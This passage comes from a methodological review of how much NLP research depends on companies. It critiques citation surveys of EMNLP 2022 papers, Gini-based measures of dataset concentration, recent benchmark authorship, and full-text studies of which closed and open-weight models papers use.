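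Industry's average relative gain is still about twice academia's, at 20.7 against 9.2 percent for all-time records and 41.6 against 21.4 percent under restrictions. Three of the ten papers with the largest gains introduced a new pretrained model. Aitken's group point out that none of the three was academic, and take this as a possible sign that companies are more likely to succeed at training such models. But two of the three count as academic under the majority rule.

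The any-author rule makes sense for studying access to company resources. But it counts a joint project's new dataset as something universities could get only from a company, which is not necessarily true.

### Popular artifacts and their ancestors

The actual share is based on citations, while the expected share is based on papers, so a single popular artifact can create a large gap between them. If 100 artifacts, 13 of them from companies, each received one citation, companies would have 13 percent of the total. If one company model instead became a standard tool and received 75 citations, while the other 99 artifacts still received one each, companies would have 87 of 174 citations, or half. That is nearly four times the expected share, although the other 12 company artifacts would be no more popular than the academic ones.

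It is reasonable for the survey to count these repeated citations, because if most of a field uses one Google model, the field does depend on Google. But the same ratio could also arise if researchers preferred company artifacts in general. Counting each cited artifact once would help separate the two, as would basing the expected share on all citations to NLP papers rather than on the number of papers.

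Tracing models back to the ones they were built from adds industry citations. Suppose ten papers use a model that a university made by training Google's BERT further on medical text. Tracing adds ten industry citations to the ten academic ones, which raises industry's share from zero to half.

Counting this way makes sense because the university might never have built its model without Google's. The result indicates whose computing the papers ultimately depend on, but is less useful for finding out whose models researchers chose. Aitken and colleagues give only the combined count, in which the 87 papers with a pretrained model have about two model citations each.

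Repetition also makes the results less certain than the number of citations suggests, because a paper often compares many of its scores with the same few systems. Aitken's group defend their sample size by noting that the main results use several citations from each paper. If the 1,458 prior bests were independent, a share of 50 percent would have a margin of error below 3 percentage points. In the extreme case where each paper's comparisons were all with the same kind of institution, the margin would be about 10 points. It would be even wider for 2022, because only some of the citations are to that year's work.

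The pretrained-model result is least affected by these problems because it is a direct count of papers, and the most familiar example, BERT, is a company model under either rule, since all four of its authors worked at Google. Companies also clearly supplied a large share of the datasets and comparison scores, but the evidence that this share was far higher than expected is weak. The excess could be close to zero when measured against other papers at the same conference.

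### Reliance, capture and disclosure

Aitken and colleagues' own definition requires them to show that researchers could not succeed without industry's artifacts. Thirteen papers got into EMNLP 2022 without any pretrained model, seven of them academic, so some kinds of research could still succeed. They note that such papers may still need a lot of computing power if they involve training a large model from scratch. They also conclude that publishing at leading conferences without company artifacts or contributions is "becoming increasingly infeasible", but one year of accepted papers cannot show a change over time.

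They are more careful about capture and say their work does not prove it. Their definition covers changes in what researchers study and in how they discuss their results. They say it would help to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and to have proof of companies' intent, which often comes out through litigation.

The thesis that includes the survey, *Parameter-Efficient Tuning as a Response to Corporate Capture in Natural Language Processing*, goes further than the published paper. It suggests that "corporate capture" may be the better name for collaboration once collaboration becomes necessary. A university group that uses BERT because it has nothing better, but studies exactly what it would have studied anyway, might be captured in this sense, though not in the published paper's.

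The thesis also has an example of dependence influencing the choice of topic. Its other main chapter presents prefix-propagation, a method that uses less computing to adapt models that read long documents. It matched full fine-tuning on classification tasks, and methods of this type cut the computing needed by roughly half. The researchers deliberately framed the project so that they would not need a company's resources. Companies' advantage in computing helped make the topic attractive, though no company chose it. This is only one case, and methods that need less computing would be useful even if universities had plenty of computers.

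Two of the proposals from Aitken and colleagues would make later surveys more accurate. They want conferences to require every paper to list all its funding sources, and the Anthology to label each paper's funding as public, private or mixed, next to its existing tags for software and prize-winning papers. The labels would reveal company grants, which authors' affiliations don't show. Citation studies would also need labels on older papers, since many of the artifacts researchers use are several years old.

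Aitken's group would also like conferences to reserve places for papers from groups with different amounts of computing power, though they admit they don't know how authors should report how much they have. They also suggest reserving places for papers without a record score. ACL's 2023 reviewing policy already discouraged reviewers from rejecting papers for lacking one, but Aitken's group think reviewers still do this. The abstract of one academic paper in their sample claims a state-of-the-art result, but the method did worse than a prior best on nearly every score, by 18.8 percent on average. They think the method was worth publishing and that pressure to report record scores may have led to the claim.

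Finally, Aitken's group criticise the conferences' Industry Track, which is for papers on real-world systems. It doesn't separate academic from company research, because academics can submit to it and companies can submit to the main conference. Fifteen of the 100 sampled papers, all from the main conference, had no public code, and 11 of those 15 had a company author. The group ask whether papers with private code should be eligible only for the Industry Track.

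## Who makes the datasets that papers use

Aitken and colleagues sorted the makers of datasets into universities, nonprofits and companies. Koch and colleagues had earlier counted dataset uses by individual institution, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue run by researchers at Facebook. Volunteers added papers and datasets to the catalogue, and software searched new papers for the datasets' names. The count covers 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets in 26,535 papers, and a paper that uses three datasets adds three uses. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses.

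The papers come from all of machine learning, not only NLP. For 2015–2020, the catalogue held 59 percent of the papers from ten leading conferences, including ACL, but those papers had received 89 percent of the citations to all papers from these conferences. Most of the missing papers had few citations, so including them would probably not have changed which institutions ranked highest.

### Elite institutions are mostly not companies

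Koch's group credited each dataset to the employer of its paper's last author, who usually leads the research team. They also tried a looser count, which included uses even when the paper using the dataset shared no task label with it. Nine institutions accounted for more than half of the 78,289 uses in this count. The table lists them from most uses to fewest, with a well-known dataset credited to each.

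| Institution | Type | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | University | ImageNet (photographs) |
| Stanford | University | SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia) |
| Microsoft | Company | COCO (photographs) |
| AT&T | Company | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
| Max Planck | Public research institute | Cityscapes (street scenes) |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | University | CelebA (faces) |
| Google | Company | Natural Questions (search queries), among others |
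| New York University | University | GLUE (language tasks), among others |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Graduate school | KITTI (driving scenes) |

Only three of the nine institutions on the list are companies. The list is good evidence that a few prestigious institutions supply much of the data, but not that industry does.

It also depends on a few very popular datasets. In the stricter count, eight datasets had more than 500 uses each. Seven of them appear in the table, each beside a different institution, and the eighth is the Penn Treebank. In AIhub's 2022 interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch said there were about 400 institutions and that the leading ones mostly got their uses from one or two datasets. Adding one missing source would have reduced the twelve institutions to seven. The affiliation index lacked the work that introduced CIFAR-10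 and CIFAR-100, two popular image collections from the University of Toronto.

Six of the eight most-used datasets contain images. The two that contain text, SQuAD and the Penn Treebank, both came from universities.

### How the Gini coefficient works

Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every dataset gets the same number of uses and approaches 1 when one dataset gets nearly all of them. The formula is:

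G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n × Σⱼ xⱼ)

Here *n* is the number of datasets and xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset *i*. Suppose four datasets have 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses. Three of the six possible pairs differ by 60 and the other three don't differ at all, so the differences add up to 180. The formula counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 360. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, so G is 0.45.

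With only four datasets, G can't exceed 0.75, even if one dataset gets every use. Koch's group corrects for this by multiplying G by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of datasets. Here that factor is 4/3, which raises the result to 0.60.

| Uses of the four datasets | Top line | G | Corrected G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 360 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 480 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
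| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 600 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In 2020, the median machine-learning task had a corrected Gini coefficient of 0.60 across datasets. The coefficient across institutions for the whole catalogue had risen above 0.80.

The coefficient does not depend on who made the most-used dataset. It is 0.80 whether a Google dataset has 85 uses and three university datasets have 5 each, or a Stanford dataset has 85 and three company datasets have 5 each.

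The coefficient also rises when people publish datasets that hardly anyone uses. Adding six datasets with one use each to the 70, 10, 10, 10 example raises the corrected coefficient from 0.60 to 0.79, although the most-used dataset's share falls from 70 to 66 percent. This could explain part of the rise across institutions from 0.38 in 2011 to 0.80 in 2020 in the looser count, because the catalogue was growing throughout. Koch's group adjusted for years when the catalogue was unusually large or small, but not for its steady growth.

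### Why NLP looked different

Dataset use within tasks became concentrated more slowly in NLP. Across machine learning, the statistical model predicted that a typical task's Gini coefficient, which measures this concentration, would rise by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The model's coefficients for NLP imply almost no rise. This result is fragile. The direction of the NLP trend changed between versions of the model, and the difference between NLP and other fields lost statistical significance when Koch's group added smaller tasks.

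NLP researchers were more likely than others to make datasets for the task they were working on. In the median NLP community, 76.0 percent of the datasets used were made for that community's task, compared with 62.5 percent across all communities. NLP researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks less often. Borrowing accounted for 27 percent of dataset use in the median NLP community, compared with 58 percent overall and 72 percent in computer vision.

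Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to obtain and label than images, or that larger communities are more likely to produce their own data. The NLP communities they studied had a median of 76 dataset uses, compared with 55 across all tasks. None of the researchers worked in NLP, and Koch told AIhub that they had been hesitant to interpret why NLP differed.

Language differences may be part of the explanation. *Shoulders of Giants* points out that researchers usually can't use a dataset in one language to study another. A group that wants to find people's names in Swahili text needs Swahili examples. Many NLP tasks also need their own labels. A translation system, for example, learns from sentences paired with their translations, which a collection of film reviews doesn't provide.

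The 76 percent figure doesn't measure who made the data. If Google releases a question-answering dataset and question-answering researchers use it, that dataset counts as made for the task. NLP researchers could therefore have many purpose-built datasets and still get most of them from companies.

### Comparison with the EMNLP 2022 papers

Koch's list has twice as many universities and public institutes as companies, while Aitken's group found that companies received most dataset citations to work from 2022. These findings don't contradict each other, since a list of institutions doesn't show industry's share of uses, and Koch and colleagues don't report that share for NLP. Still, the difference in emphasis is large enough to need explaining.

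The unit of counting probably matters little, because both studies count roughly one use per dataset per paper. The research field matters more, because a ranking led by ImageNet, MNIST and COCO mostly reflects computer vision.

Counts could also differ greatly depending on how they classify joint datasets. GLUE, for example, is industrial under Aitken's any-author rule but academic in Koch's count, because its last author was at New York University. Such joint work is common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for large language models, classified 230 benchmark papers as academic, 186 as mixed, 33 as industrial and 4 as something else. Companies had a part in 48 percent of these papers but wrote only 7 percent alone.

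But the labelling rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Aitken's main results changed little under a majority rule. The age of the datasets also matters. Aitken's company majority was for work from 2022, and older work was more often academic. Koch's count ends before 2022 and includes datasets of any age, some of them from the 1990s. Field and period probably account for most of the difference. Koch's data are public, so somebody could check this by labelling only the text datasets under both rules.

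### Many datasets, few of them popular

*AtlasNLP* (2026) found 13,462 papers or other records in the ACL Anthology, up to 2025, whose main contributions included a new or substantially extended dataset, or about one record in nine. A language model did most of the sorting. When people checked 400 of its results, they found that it often misclassified reused datasets as new, so the project tightened its criteria and ran the sorting again.

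Most benchmarks get little use. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) also used Papers With Code in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They found that only half of the 1,318 NLP benchmarks with at least one recorded result had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 10 percent of NLP datasets were used as much as the other 90 percent combined. In computer vision, the top 5 percent were used as much as all the rest.

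Part of this concentration comes from age, since older datasets have had longer to gain users. Ott and colleagues therefore looked separately at datasets with first results in 2018. Among these, the top 22 percent of NLP datasets were used as much as the rest combined, compared with the top 21 percent in computer vision. The gap between the two fields almost disappears, which suggests that computer vision was more concentrated largely because of its popular older datasets. NLP may have had fewer datasets like ImageNet.

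New benchmarks can still replace old ones, because systems eventually do so well on a benchmark that their scores no longer show which is better. Ott and colleagues found that new record scores stopped appearing on many NLP benchmarks from 2019 onwards. Each time this happens, whoever makes the replacement has a chance to set the next standard.

Some datasets go unused because other researchers can't find them. *Shoulders of Giants* examined 355 NLP papers. Among the main-conference papers that produced something new, 44 percent didn't say whether they would release it, compared with 33 percent at LREC, a conference devoted to language resources. But 36 percent of the LREC papers that promised to release data gave no link.

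The same study followed links in a second sample of 430 papers from 2020–2023 that had promised to release something. Of the 272 data repositories the study recorded, 188 were on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Many university datasets therefore reach users through a company that had no part in making them. The study didn't separate university datasets from company ones, so it can't show which are easier to find.

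### Who makes the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) used a June 2025 snapshot of a registry of language-model benchmarks to build a network linking benchmarks, authors and institutions. They ranked the institutions by their number of links. Google came first, followed by Microsoft, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The top ten held three companies, six universities and a category for unknown affiliations, a mix much like that in Koch's list of nine.

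Google's lead may be exaggerated. It had links to 17.5 percent of the network, or about 420 other points. BIG-bench, a collection of tasks that Google organised with about 450 authors from many institutions, had about 450 links. Cebrian and colleagues gave Google's Gemini model each paper's title and year and asked for the author's affiliation. A model answering from memory could easily assign BIG-bench's outside contributors to Google, the project's best-known organiser.

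Their concentration figures are also inconsistent, so the ranking is more useful than any of these numbers. The text gives a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for institutions, a table gives 0.675, and a chart gives 0.889 for countries. They put the leading institution's share of influence at 31 percent but also report 0.042 for an index that adds up the squares of all the shares, when a 31 percent share alone would contribute 0.096.

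Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, compiled a more recent list of benchmarks. They took those cited in at least two of five model developers' reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and added others from papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Their list doesn't show which source each benchmark came from, but the ten below don't come from the conference, so at least two of the companies' reports should have cited each of them.

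| Benchmark | What it tests | Makers | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | New York University, with Cohere and Anthropic | University |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Nonprofit and company |
| AIME | High-school competition mathematics | Mathematical Association of America | Nonprofit |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | Google DeepMind | Company |
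| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in software | OpenAI, from a Princeton and Chicago benchmark | Company |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software tasks | Scale AI | Company |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | Stanford and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit | University and nonprofit |
| τ²-bench | Customer service using software tools | Sierra, with the University of Toronto | Company |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | University of Hong Kong; Salesforce helped make the original | University |
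| GDPval | Professional work, such as reports | OpenAI | Company |

Companies led five of the ten benchmarks and had some part in at least eight. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind led benchmarks that rank their own models. Scale AI sells data to model developers, and Sierra sells customer-service agents.

Companies chose these tests for their reports, so the table may overstate industry's role in the benchmarks that NLP papers use. Some tests appear in both, though. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, tested s1 on AIME problems. Industry's role in creating benchmarks looks less unusual, since 48 percent of benchmark papers have a company author, close to the 44 percent in the EMNLP 2022 sample as a whole. If companies have an advantage in benchmarks, it may be that people adopt theirs more often.

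Some datasets, such as SWE-bench Verified, are hard to credit to one maker. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago built the original SWE-bench from real bug reports. OpenAI then paid software developers to check the problems and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, the version that most model developers reported results on. OpenAI has since stopped using it in internal evaluations, argued for abandoning it, and published two of its tasks as examples of unreliable grading.

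Company-made benchmarks were not clearly better or worse than others in the audit. Wang and colleagues used an Anthropic model to look for tasks with serious faults, such as wrong answers or missing instructions. It flagged none of the 114 τ²-bench tasks they examined and 80 of the 220 in GDPval. It also flagged 5 of the 198 GPQA questions and 137 of 500 from Humanity's Last Exam. These figures are rough, since in a trial on Terminal-Bench 2, between 58 and 71 percent of the model's findings matched faults that the benchmark's maintainers had set out to fix, though some of the other findings were also genuine.

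### Test data and training data

Most of the benchmarks in the table are only for testing. Older datasets were often used for both training and testing. SQuAD, for example, came with tens of thousands of questions for training a system and a smaller set for testing it. Koch's and Aitken's counts don't separate the two uses, so they can't show whether companies supply more of the training data or more of the tests.

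A familiar benchmark is usually harder to replace than training data, so a company whose benchmark becomes standard has more influence over how researchers judge success than one whose training set is just convenient.

Training data can also come from a company's model even when no company employee helped write the paper. For example, Google's Gemini produced the worked solutions for s1. In 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions and responses for Alpaca, then trained a Meta model on them. Counting datasets by author affiliation credits the Alpaca data to Stanford.

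Aitken's group traced which earlier models the pretrained models were derived from, but did not trace the origins of datasets in the same way. Recording which model generated the data would raise industry's share by an unknown amount, probably more for recent papers than for those from 2022.

Benchmarks can also depend on company models. Wang and colleagues note that many safety and retrieval benchmarks use a language model as the judge because their answers are too complicated to check automatically against a key. If the judge is a closed model, even a benchmark written entirely at a university needs a company's service to score the answers.

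## Which models papers use, measured from their full texts

Universities created many of the datasets that researchers use, but companies build nearly all the best-known models. Industry's share of the ten largest AI models, averaged over three years, rose from an estimated 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed ranked the models by number of parameters, according to Eastwood's *Study*, an article about this research for MIT's business school.

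More recent figures cover "notable" models instead of the largest ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6 percent), companies and universities jointly built five, and only one was academic. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put industry's share at 60 percent for 2023 and nearly 90 percent for 2024. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models for reasons such as a record result, historical importance or many citations. Size doesn't determine whether a model makes the list, so the 91.6 percent doesn't mean that industry's share has fallen from 96 percent.

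The labels also follow a different rule from the one Aitken and colleagues used. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, Epoch AI labels a model a collaboration when universities and companies each supply at least 30 percent of its authors, so one company author out of six would not be enough. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the notable models from 2025, so most of its work on the list must be labeled as industry or collaboration.

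Two studies from 2026 measured directly which models researchers use, with software that analyzed the full texts of papers. The earlier evidence doesn't show this, because the list would look the same even if every NLP group used the one academic model on it.

### Extracting models from 74,029 papers

Dong and colleagues took the ACL Anthology papers published from 2018 to June 2026, removed the bibliographies, and gave the rest of each paper to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. They told it to list every model the authors ran, including those run only for comparison, but to skip models that a paper only cited. It also had to copy a short passage from the paper as evidence.

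The group then used rules to sort the models into closed models, open-weight large language models, and older pretrained models such as BERT. They checked 425 extracted models from 100 papers by hand and found 94.6 percent correct. They also repeated the whole extraction with a model from Alibaba, whose results matched Gemma's 96.7 percent of the time.

The hand check started from the models Gemma had listed, so it doesn't show how many Gemma missed. The second extraction is somewhat reassuring, but two language models may well overlook the same things.

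### Closed and open-weight models

Of the 42,019 papers published since the start of 2023, 47.8 percent used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of the papers that used one, 95 percent used OpenAI's. Slightly more papers, 53.6 percent, used open-weight large language models, which came mostly from other companies.

| Developer | Papers using its closed models | Papers using its open-weight models |
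|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19,619 | not listed |
| Meta | not listed | 15,126 |
| Alibaba | 566 | 8,788 |
| Mistral AI | not listed | 5,359 |
| Google | 4,793 | 4,372 |
| DeepSeek | not listed | 3,815 |
| Anthropic | 3,383 | not listed |

These counts start in 2018, and a paper that used models from several developers appears in several rows. About two-thirds of the 22,883 papers that used an open-weight model used one from Meta, mainly Llama. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also found that Llama was the most frequently used family in its sample of mostly NLP papers. But older models have had more time to accumulate papers, and Meta released the first Llama in early 2023, well before the versions of Alibaba's Qwen that are now most popular.

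The yearly figures for the three main conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) give a better idea of current practice.

| Year | Closed model | Open-weight model | BERT-era model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 23% | 82% |
| 2024 | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| 2025 | 65% | 82% | 44% |
| 2026, to June | 65% | 88% | 31% |

Closed models spread quickly and then levelled off, while open-weight models kept spreading. At least 53 percent of the 2026 papers must have used both kinds, since the two shares, 65 and 88 percent, add up to 153 percent.

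This weakens two of the conclusions that Dong and colleagues draw from OpenAI's 95 percent. The first is that much of what the field knows about language models is knowledge about one company's product. That is a fair worry for papers that tested only GPT, but most recent papers at the main conferences also ran a model that anyone can download. The second is that the concentration indicates "no adequate substitute exists". But GPT may be popular for other reasons, such as reviewers expecting to see it or OpenAI's service being easier to call than a model is to run.

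Their counts also don't record what a model was used for. A paper that used GPT-4 to write all its training data counts the same as one that added GPT-4 as an extra row in a results table, though only the first depends heavily on it.

The open-weight models in these papers are mostly fairly small, with a median size of 8 billion parameters. Models of 7 or 8 billion made up 44 percent of the mentions with a known size. Few groups seem to be training such models from scratch. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that 13.3 percent of the papers it covered dealt with pretraining, 36.1 percent with analysing or adapting a model after training, and 48.7 percent with how models produce their answers.

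### Retired models

A company can withdraw a closed model at any time. Dong and colleagues compared the closed models in the papers they studied with the retirement dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish. A version is deprecated once the company has announced its retirement, though it may keep running for months afterwards.

| Status on 24 June 2026 | Papers | Share of closed-model papers |
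|---|---|---|
| At least one version deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one version shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All closed models shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The last row is the most serious, because nobody can rerun any of those papers' closed-model experiments through an official service. Papers in the row above it may have used several systems, only one of which is now unavailable.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. When a paper said just "GPT-4", the group applied the retirement dates for that family of models, reasoning that companies usually retire a whole line at once. But their own list of dates includes exceptions such as GPT-4o, where OpenAI had announced the retirement of the May 2024 version but not of the two later ones. GPT-4o appears in 6,502 papers, so how the group treated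 that one name could change the total substantially.

Dong and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they left out model names they couldn't match to any date. This reasoning holds for the omitted names, but a paper that wrote "GPT-4o" and used a later version could still be wrongly placed in the deprecated group.

The number of papers that used a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Much of the increase probably came from OpenAI's announcement on 22 April 2026 that it would shut down versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini on 23 October. If OpenAI kept to that date, the share of papers that used a model since shut down is now well above 34.3 percent.

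Retiring a model doesn't make the conclusions of papers that used it wrong, and Dong and colleagues say they looked only at whether someone could rerun the experiments. They cite a study of 85 software-engineering papers that relied on OpenAI models, which concluded that nobody could fully reproduce any of them, for several reasons including retired models.

The group propose a checklist on which authors would report each model's exact version, how they accessed it, what it cost, whether the company has announced that it will be retired, and how others could check the results once it is no longer available. For example, authors could release the model's raw answers or also report results from an open-weight model. None of the four existing checklists the group reviewed, including those of ACL and NeurIPS, covers model retirement.

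### Countries and institutions

To compare countries, Dong and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. The table covers 2023 to June 2026.

| Authors' country | Closed model | Open-weight model | BERT-era model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 55.5% | 68.3% | 51.1% |
| United States | 56.4% | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| South Korea | 62.8% | 65.2% | 54.8% |
| Germany | 33.6% | 43.2% | 62.6% |
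| India | 32.2% | 38.7% | 68.0% |
| France | 24.9% | 33.8% | 61.1% |
| Bangladesh | 23.7% | 31.4% | 80.3% |

Researchers in China used closed American models about as often as researchers in the United States did. German and French researchers used both kinds of large language model much less.

Some of these gaps may come from where people publish. The Anthology includes many workshops and smaller conferences, where papers adopt new models later. At the three main conferences, 69 percent of papers since 2023 used an open-weight model, while the published totals imply about 47 percent for the rest of the Anthology. The country figures don't adjust for this difference, so a country whose researchers mostly publish at workshops would look slow to adopt new models even if they adopted them as quickly as other researchers at those workshops.

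Papers from richer countries used open-weight models more often. In 2025, a share of papers using these models that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 32 percent higher GDP per person, while the same difference for BERT-era models was associated with 26 percent lower GDP per person. Dong and colleagues found that the link with wealth that year was weakest for closed models, which makes sense because using them requires no expensive hardware. But in 2024, the link was stronger for closed models (27 percent) than for open-weight ones (20 percent).

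They also calculated a Gini coefficient for each kind of model to measure whether a few institutions account for most of its use. Koch and colleagues had used the same measure to see whether a few institutions made most of the datasets. For closed models, the coefficient fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, close to the 0.81 for BERT-era models. For open-weight models above 70 billion parameters, it was still 0.90.

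Dong and colleagues read the higher figure as a sign of unequal access, since the largest models need the most hardware. But the coefficient is also high for anything rare. If *k* out of *n* institutions use a model equally often and the others never use it, the coefficient is 1 − k/n. With 20 users among 1,000 institutions, that is 0.98, even if the other 980 could have used the model but didn't want to. Few NLP papers used closed models in 2021, so a figure near 1 was almost inevitable. Calculating the coefficient for the same number of randomly drawn papers would show how much of the 0.90 comes from rarity.

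### GPT and Qwen across the sciences

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21.3 million papers from all fields for the names of generative language models. Many matches were misleading. "Solar" is the name of a language model, but in most papers the word refers to the sun. Papers that do refer to a model may only be describing other people's work with GPT-4, or acknowledging that ChatGPT corrected their grammar.

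To deal with these problems, Dunivin first used a dictionary search to find possible model names. For names with other common meanings, a classifier predicted from the surrounding text whether the authors meant the language model. A second classifier predicted whether the authors had used the model themselves, and a third removed statements about using AI to help write the paper.

| Papers remaining after each step | |
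|---|---|
| Possible model name in the text | 339,787 |
| Name refers to a language model | 220,844 |
| Authors used the model | 178,531 |
| Use goes beyond a statement about AI assistance | 167,451 |
| Published from January 2023 to June 2026 | 157,446 |

To train the first two classifiers, Dunivin labelled 150 passages by hand for each question, checked that a DeepSeek model gave similar answers, and had it label 1,500 passages per question. DeepSeek's labels matched the human labels 92 percent of the time on whether the authors had used a model, and the final classifier matched DeepSeek's labels 89 percent of the time. One misjudged passage is enough to add a model to a paper's list, so the results probably include some models that authors only discussed.

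Dunivin then separated papers that used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from papers that used several. Papers that use several families often do so to compare models, so papers that use only one are better evidence of what researchers choose when they just need a model for a task.

Among papers that use a single model family, GPT's share fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's rose to 22.0 percent. Llama's share peaked at 12.0 percent in 2025 and then declined.

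| Family, 2026 | Developer | Single-family papers | Multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | Google | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 0.7% | 6.4% |
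| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Other open-weight families | Various | 7.0% | 31.2% |

Altogether, 44.0 percent of single-family papers in 2026 used an open-weight model. Trišović and colleagues found a higher share, with open-weight models making up 78 percent of the models scientists had adopted since 2019, but they also counted models for images and biology, and only a quarter of the adoptions were of language models. In their data, use of closed models also grew quickly, by 423 percent a year from 2020 to 2023.

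Computer science was the main topic of 56 percent of Dunivin's single-family papers and 71 percent of the multi-family ones. The figures therefore describe AI research and its applications in general, not only NLP.

### Who chooses Qwen

Authors at Chinese institutions account for much of Qwen's rise. Dunivin compared papers that used a single model family, separating those whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution from those with no visible link to China. After adjusting for date and research field, the first group used a Chinese open-weight model 37.1 percent of the time in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent for the second. For open-weight models from other countries, the figures were 15.0 and 18.5 percent.

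Dunivin concludes that a general preference for openness doesn't explain the pattern, because it would also lead Chinese institutions to choose Llama and other foreign open-weight models more often. But a single-family paper uses models from only one family, so someone who insists on an open-weight model and thinks Qwen is the best one won't also pick Llama. A preference for openness could therefore raise Qwen's share and lower Llama's, which weakens the argument. Price, quality in Chinese and access to foreign services could also matter, and Dunivin says the data can't separate these factors.

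Chinese institutions also account for only part of the change. Among papers with known affiliations, the share of single-family papers using an open-weight model rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Chinese institutions contributed 10.2 points of this rise, although they wrote only about a quarter of the 2026 papers. Papers with no visible link to China contributed 9.2 points. The rest came from papers by authors with Chinese names at institutions elsewhere, whom Dunivin identified with a rough name classifier.

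The biggest weakness is missing affiliations. Dunivin could find a country for the first or last author of only 39.5 percent of the Qwen papers from 2026. Affiliations that year were missing especially often for open-weight papers by authors with Chinese names, so the real difference between Chinese and other institutions could be larger than estimated.

Many Chinese NLP researchers seem to have started using Qwen without giving up GPT. More than half of the Anthology papers since 2023 credited to authors in China used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

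### How much comes from companies

Neither study sorted developers into companies and universities, but Dunivin's table gives a rough minimum for the company share. Companies develop all ten named families, which together make up about 91 percent of single-family papers in 2026. The true share is probably higher, because some of the other open-weight families also come from companies, and a few papers used closed models that aren't in the table.

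Papers that use several model families count toward more than one percentage, so the percentages can't be added together. If each family is counted once for every paper that used it, the ten company families account for about 82 percent of all uses in 2026. This figure is probably lower because researchers who compare many models are more likely to include one from a university or a nonprofit.

Both minimums use Dunivin's grouping of models into families, which can place a university's adapted version of Llama under Llama. They therefore count papers that used a model with company origins, much as Aitken's group did by tracing models back to the ones they were derived from.

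The Anthology figures from Dong and colleagues support only a much weaker minimum. At least 47.8 percent of papers since 2023 used a company's model, because that share used a closed model from one of three companies. Adding the papers that used Llama or Qwen to this share would count many papers twice. The group has published its data, so someone could label each model by developer and calculate the actual share.

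The number of companies involved has changed most. Among papers that used a single model family, four out of five chose OpenAI's GPT in 2023. By 2026, OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and Google together had about the same share. Dunivin describes scientific dependence as "distributed rather than dissolved", which seems right. Researchers who dislike OpenAI's prices or model retirement dates now have several good alternatives, some of which run on their own computers. They can do without any single company more easily, but nearly all the alternatives come from other companies.

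### Downloads from Hugging Face

Download counts seem to show the opposite. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025 and found that companies' share had fallen by almost half.

| Who uploaded the model | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
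| Individual user | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| University | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Online community | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Nonprofit | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Hugging Face doesn't offer closed models such as GPT-4 for download, so a fair comparison must leave them out of the paper counts too, but excluding them makes little difference. Of the 2026 papers that used a single, open-weight model family, at least 84 percent used one of the seven company-built open-weight families in Dunivin's table.

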